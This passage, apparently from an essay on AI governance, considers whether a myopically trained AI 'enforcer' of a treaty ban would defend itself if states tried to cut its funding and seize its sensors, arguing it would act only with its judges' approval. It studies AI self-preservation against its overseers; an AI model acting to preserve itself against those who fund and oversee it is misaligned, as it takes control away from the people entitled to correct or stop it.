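The argument about surviving enemies also relies on an institution that aims to maintain its own dominance, at least as a means to something else. Short-sighted training is supposed to keep this aim out of the enforcer. If several states plan to cut off its funding and seize its sensors, the enforcer will propose a defence only if it has learned that its judges approve of such proposals. If the judges hesitate, or belong to those states, it will do nothing to save itself. Most of the treaty's parties would probably want this, but then they can't count on the enforcer to defend the ban for a million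 years.
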